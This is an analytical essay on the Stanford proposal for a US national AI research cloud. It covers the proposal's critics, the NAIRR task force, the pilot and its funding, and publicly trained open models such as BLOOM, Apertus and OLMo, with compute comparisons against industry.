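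Etchemendy's worry seems exaggerated for a general research service. The Department of Energy has usually kept its supercomputers for about seven years, and Ho and colleagues calculated that two of the retired ones, Titan and Mira, would still have ranked about 19th and 29th in the world. That ranking uses a benchmark for scientific computing, so it is a poor guide to how well they would train AI models. A graduate student can still fine-tune a small model on an old GPU, but old hardware is a much bigger handicap for a team trying to keep up with industry's largest models. Etchemendy's argument is therefore stronger against public machines for building foundation models than against public machines in general.

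The critics overstated their case when they claimed there was no alternative to the technology companies. Oak Ridge was already running Summit, which IBM had built under contract, and Compute Canada was running five systems at universities. Academics had trained a large protein model on Oak Ridge's machines. The critics' argument about software was stronger, since Ho and colleagues agreed that nobody had shown a public system could be as easy to use at this scale.

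Dependence is a more serious concern than the subsidy. Renting the equivalent of the Summit supercomputer from Amazon would cost about $290 million a year, while five of the big technology companies spent a combined $80 billion on research and development in 2018. But AI Now and Data & Society gave no example of a research contract that had made a company harder to regulate.

Ho and his co-authors replied in their op-ed that AI research was already concentrated in private companies ("We're already there") and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. This doesn't answer the objection, because government spending on more of the same could also make the concentration worse. The pilot is a better answer. In the op-ed they wrote that the government would pay for cloud credits while it built public computing for the long term, but the white paper gave the pilot no size, budget or deadline,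 and left the choice between public and private machines until the results were in. After several years of buying credits, the government might find it difficult to stop.

The op-ed also responded to critics on the other side, who thought the government should leave the infrastructure to private companies and have them only supply credits to academics. The cost studies are good evidence against this view.

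AI Now and Data & Society made four other arguments:

- **Harm.** Large models reproduce bias and use a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues acknowledged both problems, and cited an estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tons of carbon dioxide, about 35 times an average American's yearly emissions. At that rate, a Summit that did nothing but train GPT-3s would emit as much as about 2,700 Americans, which is small for a national programme.
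- **Other disciplines.** Lawyers, historians and community groups also study AI, and many of them don't need compute. The critics would rather have paid for scholarships, fellowships and public forums. Ho and colleagues defined AI research broadly enough to include people who study its social effects, but a historian gains little from a GPU allocation.
- **Privacy.** The critics wanted a pause because they saw no proven way to share government data safely. One partial precedent did exist. The Coleridge Initiative, a non-profit, already ran a secure platform with over 100 datasets from 50 agencies, though not for data at the highest level of risk.
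- **China.** The critics thought that talk of a technological cold war served the companies' interests. Ho and colleagues took it as a premise that the United States should keep its lead in AI, so they did not really argue the point.

The white paper was more modest about what the cloud could achieve than the op-ed, in which Ho and colleagues wrote that it "can correct this imbalance" between industry and everyone else. In the white paper's introduction, they wrote that the cloud would not prevent the centralisation of power in the technology industry or stop all unethical uses of AI. It would make audits of large models easier but would not require any company to submit to one, and it was no substitute for antitrust law. The white paper's position is easier to defend, and in taking it Ho and colleagues conceded a good part of the critics' case.

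### Stanford's interests

Besides Stanford's lobbying and HAI's support from cloud companies, the white paper disclosed that Ho's lab had used donated credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that King had received research gifts from Mozilla, Facebook and Accenture in an earlier job. Ho and colleagues wrote that no donor took part in the research, though people from Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI attended a feedback session in August 2021, along with people from AI Now and Data & Society. They also thanked Etchemendy as an "outside expert reviewer", although he co-directed HAI.

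The cost comparison does not seem biased towards the donors. It mainly shows that Amazon charges several times what a public machine would cost, and its largest omission, the public machine's running costs, makes Amazon look worse. The recommendation to begin with rented credits does favour the companies, but the two-year wait for a new supercomputer is a good reason for it.

Ho and colleagues also wanted to bar anyone with a conflict of interest involving the cloud's vendors from reviewing proposals for extra compute. If donated credits count as a conflict, that rule would exclude Ho and perhaps many of the computer scientists best able to judge a plan to train a large model.

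## What has been built since, and have universities trained foundation models on public compute?

Universities have trained foundation models on public supercomputers, and the best example is Swiss. The United States has mostly followed Ho and colleagues' plan to share modest amounts of computing among many projects, but on a budget far below what its task force requested.

### The task force and its price

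The task force published its interim report in May 2022, after seven public meetings and discussions with 39 experts. NSF's *Bridging the resource divide for artificial intelligence research* described the NAIRR as a "federated" collection of computers, datasets and test facilities run by different organisations, which researchers would reach through one website.

In HAI's comments that July, *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*, Ho, King and colleagues (2022) wrote that a large majority of the recommendations closely matched their white paper. They objected mainly to admitting small companies with federal research grants, because agencies make 5,000 to 7,000 such awards a year. They wanted only universities to have access for the first three years, and suggested that other agencies could offer companies subsidised loans for computing.

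The task force kept the small companies in its final report of January 2023. It estimated that the NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including about $2.25 billion for computing and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million so that the equipment would stay up to date. It also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3. The white paper had not specified how much computing large projects would get, so this was a step towards the kind of research CRFM wanted.

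The total is about $433 million a year, less than half the low end of the range Li gave in 2020. Wald and King wrote an opinion piece for Semafor urging Congress to provide the full amount. ChatGPT had just become famous, and they argued that academia could not have a similar success because only the biggest companies had enough computing power and data.

Congress set aside $30 million for the NAIRR pilot for fiscal 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That is about 7% of the task force's yearly figure. It is also not clearly an increase, because the Biden administration had requested the same amount for fiscal 2025.

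Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to make the NAIRR permanent by law. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Even if it passed, Congress would have to approve the funding separately.

### The pilot and its suppliers

The pilot came from the White House instead. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024. It continued under the Trump administration, which recommended turning it into a lasting service in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Government Executive reported that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026.

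By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. A year earlier NSF had counted just over 400. The pilot therefore took on about 22 teams a month in its first 18 months and about 40 a month in the following year.

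That is fast growth for a pilot, but Ho and colleagues wanted every principal investigator to receive a basic allocation without competing for it. Even if a different full-time faculty member led each of the 900 teams, the pilot would have reached well under 1% of the country's roughly 140,000 full-time faculty.

Much of the pilot's computing comes from machines the government already funded. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists university-run systems such as Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2, along with CloudBank, the credit programme that the white paper wanted to expand. The Department of Energy contributed time on Summit, the supercomputer in the white paper's cost comparison, until it closed in late 2024. Companies donated the rest. At the launch, Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits and NVIDIA $30 million in computing and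 software. Together, these pledges were well above the pilot's federal appropriation for fiscal 2026.

This mixes renting and owning, as the white paper recommended, except that the companies donate much of the computing power that would otherwise be rented. Donations save public money, but the companies can choose what to offer and when to stop, which makes it hard to plan a multi-year training programme.

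NSF's announcements give the number of projects and partners but not GPU-hours, so they don't show how much computing a typical project receives. OpenMined's *One Year In*, a post by a non-profit partner in the pilot, cites requests for 100 million GPU-hours as a sign that "the compute is available". But the figure would be the same if those requests had gone unmet, so it doesn't show how much computing the pilot had to give.

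### An operations centre that buys no computers

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre for the NAIRR. San Diego's partner is the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director, Dan Stanzione, served on the task force. The two centres will build a single national portal, train users, coordinate the suppliers and gradually take over the pilot's work.

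NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from using the award to buy or operate hardware for research projects, though it may run supporting equipment. The centre also may not hold competitions to choose and fund new suppliers. Its $7 million a year is about an eighth of the $55 million to $65 million that the task force wanted for the organisation running the NAIRR.

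A $100 million programme for regional hubs follows the same approach. NSF plans to support up to ten consortia of universities, each with $4 million to $12 million over five years. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires the consortia to raise all the money for computing, data and software. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and teaching. Proposals for the first round were due on 4 November 2026.

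Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that regional partners would pool resources at a scale that "no federal program" could "achieve alone" (NSF's announcement of the hubs). This claim is surprising because the federal government had already built Summit, and its own task force had proposed spending $2.25 billion on resources. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell intend to support the hubs. They sell much of the equipment the hubs will need, so AI Now's worry about dependence on suppliers applies here too.

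Some universities may well raise large sums. In October 2026 more than 14 universities in ten states, mostly in the Southeast, formed a consortium to build and share computing. Its founding members had already invested about $1 billion in what Albertson (2026), in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*, calls "SI capabilities". That would be over 30 times the pilot's 2026 appropriation, though the announcement doesn't include the amount spent on computers. The hubs will probably most help regions with rich universities or state governments willing to fund them, whereas Etchemendy's original example of someone who needed help was a researcher at a college in a state like Kansas.

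NSF is paying for one large machine, Horizon, outside the NAIRR budget. It is the main system of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas centre is building, and is planned to have about 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. NSF requested another $81 million for the facility for fiscal 2027, in a budget that would cut the agency's discretionary funding from $8.75 billion to less than $4 billion. Congress refused a similar cut in 2026. Stanzione expects the facility to supply the computing that NAIRR users will need "for discovery at scale", but it also has to serve every other science.

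### Four attempts to build an open model

Four projects show what people outside the largest companies have managed to train, and who paid.

**BLOOM** (2022) came from BigScience, the volunteer project that Bommasani and colleagues had mentioned as a possible rival to industry. The company Hugging Face coordinated its more than 1,000 researchers. French public research bodies granted time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris, where BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience published the parameters and code and documented the data, though it restricted access to some of the text. BLOOM matched the size of GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier, but generally did worse on CRFM's HELM tests, which are in English.

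**Apertus** (2025) is closest to what CRFM had in mind. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They released Apertus's parameters, code and intermediate versions, along with the means to reconstruct the training data. They also removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text collected before the owners opted out.

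The Apertus team also changed the training objective, because language models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which is a problem for privacy and copyright. They used a "goldfish" objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model never learns to predict every word of a passage. An auditor can measure how much a finished model has memorised, but only somebody who controls the training can use this objective from the start. Apertus is therefore good evidence for the CRFM claim that some ethical choices have to be made during development, though it doesn't show that companies will make the same choices.

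**Marin** (2025) is Percy Liang's own project at Stanford. Its contributors post each experiment publicly before they run it and leave the failures in the record. While they were training a model with 32 billion parameters, the loss kept jumping, and they had to change the architecture partway through. Anyone can read how they diagnosed the problem, which isn't true of most open-weight models. Google provided the computing through a programme that lends researchers its AI chips for free.

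**OLMo** comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a private non-profit that publishes the model's parameters, data and code. In 2024, Ai2 trained one copy of the first version on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and another on a company's cluster. It trained the larger 2025 model on Google's cloud. NSF has since committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project in which Ai2 will build fully open models for science (NSF). NSF's share is two and a half times the pilot's 2026 appropriation. The US government is therefore paying for an open foundation model, but it chose a non-profit to lead the work, and a chip company is paying for half of it.

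The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | Who provided the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Company | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
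| BLOOM (2022) | French state | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Ai2, on Google's cloud | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Google, as a donation | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss state | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Company | not published | not published | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 |

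The Grok 4 figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Grok 4 is xAI's model from July 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 have probably used more.

Apertus used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a public university team can now train at well beyond the scale that looked out of reach in 2020. Grok 4, from the same year as Apertus, used about 80 times as much compute as Apertus did. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that the gap between community projects and industry would stay large or grow, and their prediction has held up well.

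Apertus took roughly six million GPU-hours. If renting a comparable GPU costs $2 an hour, the whole NAIRR appropriation for 2026 would pay for two and a half such runs and leave nothing for the other 900 teams. Split evenly among the teams, it would give each about 17,000 hours. The full $433 million a year would have paid for about 36 such runs.

US university researchers have also trained experimental models on public machines without the NAIRR. In 2025, researchers from the University of Maryland and elsewhere used Frontier, Oak Ridge's successor to Summit, to train Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can use more computation on a hard question without becoming a larger model. The team trained it on 800 billion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Huginn is far smaller than commercial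 models, but Bommasani and colleagues wanted universities to look for better designs, and a small model with an unusual architecture may serve that purpose better than an imitation of a recent GPT model.

### How wide is the gap now?

Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and academia produced 15.

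The hardware figures are more lopsided. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) reported in an HAI policy brief, *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, that Princeton was buying 300 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, Harvard 384 and the University of Texas at Austin 600. Meta announced a purchase of 350,000 in the same week that Princeton announced its own. Stanford's cluster, Marlowe, opened with 248.

These clusters are still useful. Assuming an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, Princeton's 300 could train a model that takes as much compute as GPT-3 in about a month. They would need about 20 months for Apertus and 130 years for Grok 4. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for each of its newer chips, all of Horizon could finish an Apertus-sized run in 18 days but would need four years for Grok 4.

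Public budgets would have to be far larger to close that gap. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 340 times the task force's six-year budget of $2.6 billion, though the comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's commitments also cover the computing it needs to serve customers. Even so, the task force's full budget would not have put universities among the largest developers.

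Falling prices also help universities. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an evaluation that costs $10,000 today would cost under $800 next year with an equally capable model. This greatly helps academics who test or apply models. It matters less for training, because Epoch AI measured the cost of getting answers from a model, and companies keep training larger models.

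### What the Stanford authors say now

HAI now calls more explicitly for universities to build models than Li and Etchemendy did in March 2020. The December 2024 brief, which Li co-wrote, says that academia "must play a leading role in developing frontier AI" and that no university can currently build a frontier system that matches industry's. Klyman and colleagues called the NAIRR pilot an excellent start that needed adequate funding, and supported the CREATE AI Act.

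Some of their numbers exaggerate the case. Their ratio of more than 225 to 1 compares the $340 billion that the AI industry invested worldwide in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that agencies of a single government, the US, gave to academic AI research. More usefully, they report that Google spent almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. A year of the task force's budget would have paid for the computing for two such models.

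Klyman and colleagues also admitted that money would not be enough. They wanted universities to change how they award credit and tenure to encourage the large teams that such models need, and they wanted the government to support new research institutions modelled partly on the national laboratories. They thought these institutions might get computing at a discount, but warned that this would not make up for a lack of their own machines. These recommendations go well beyond the 2020 proposal for a public cloud.

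Liang has pursued the same aim mainly by building Marin with chips that Google lends him. He also co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing for AI, and in 2024 Li co-founded World Labs, which builds foundation models with private investment.
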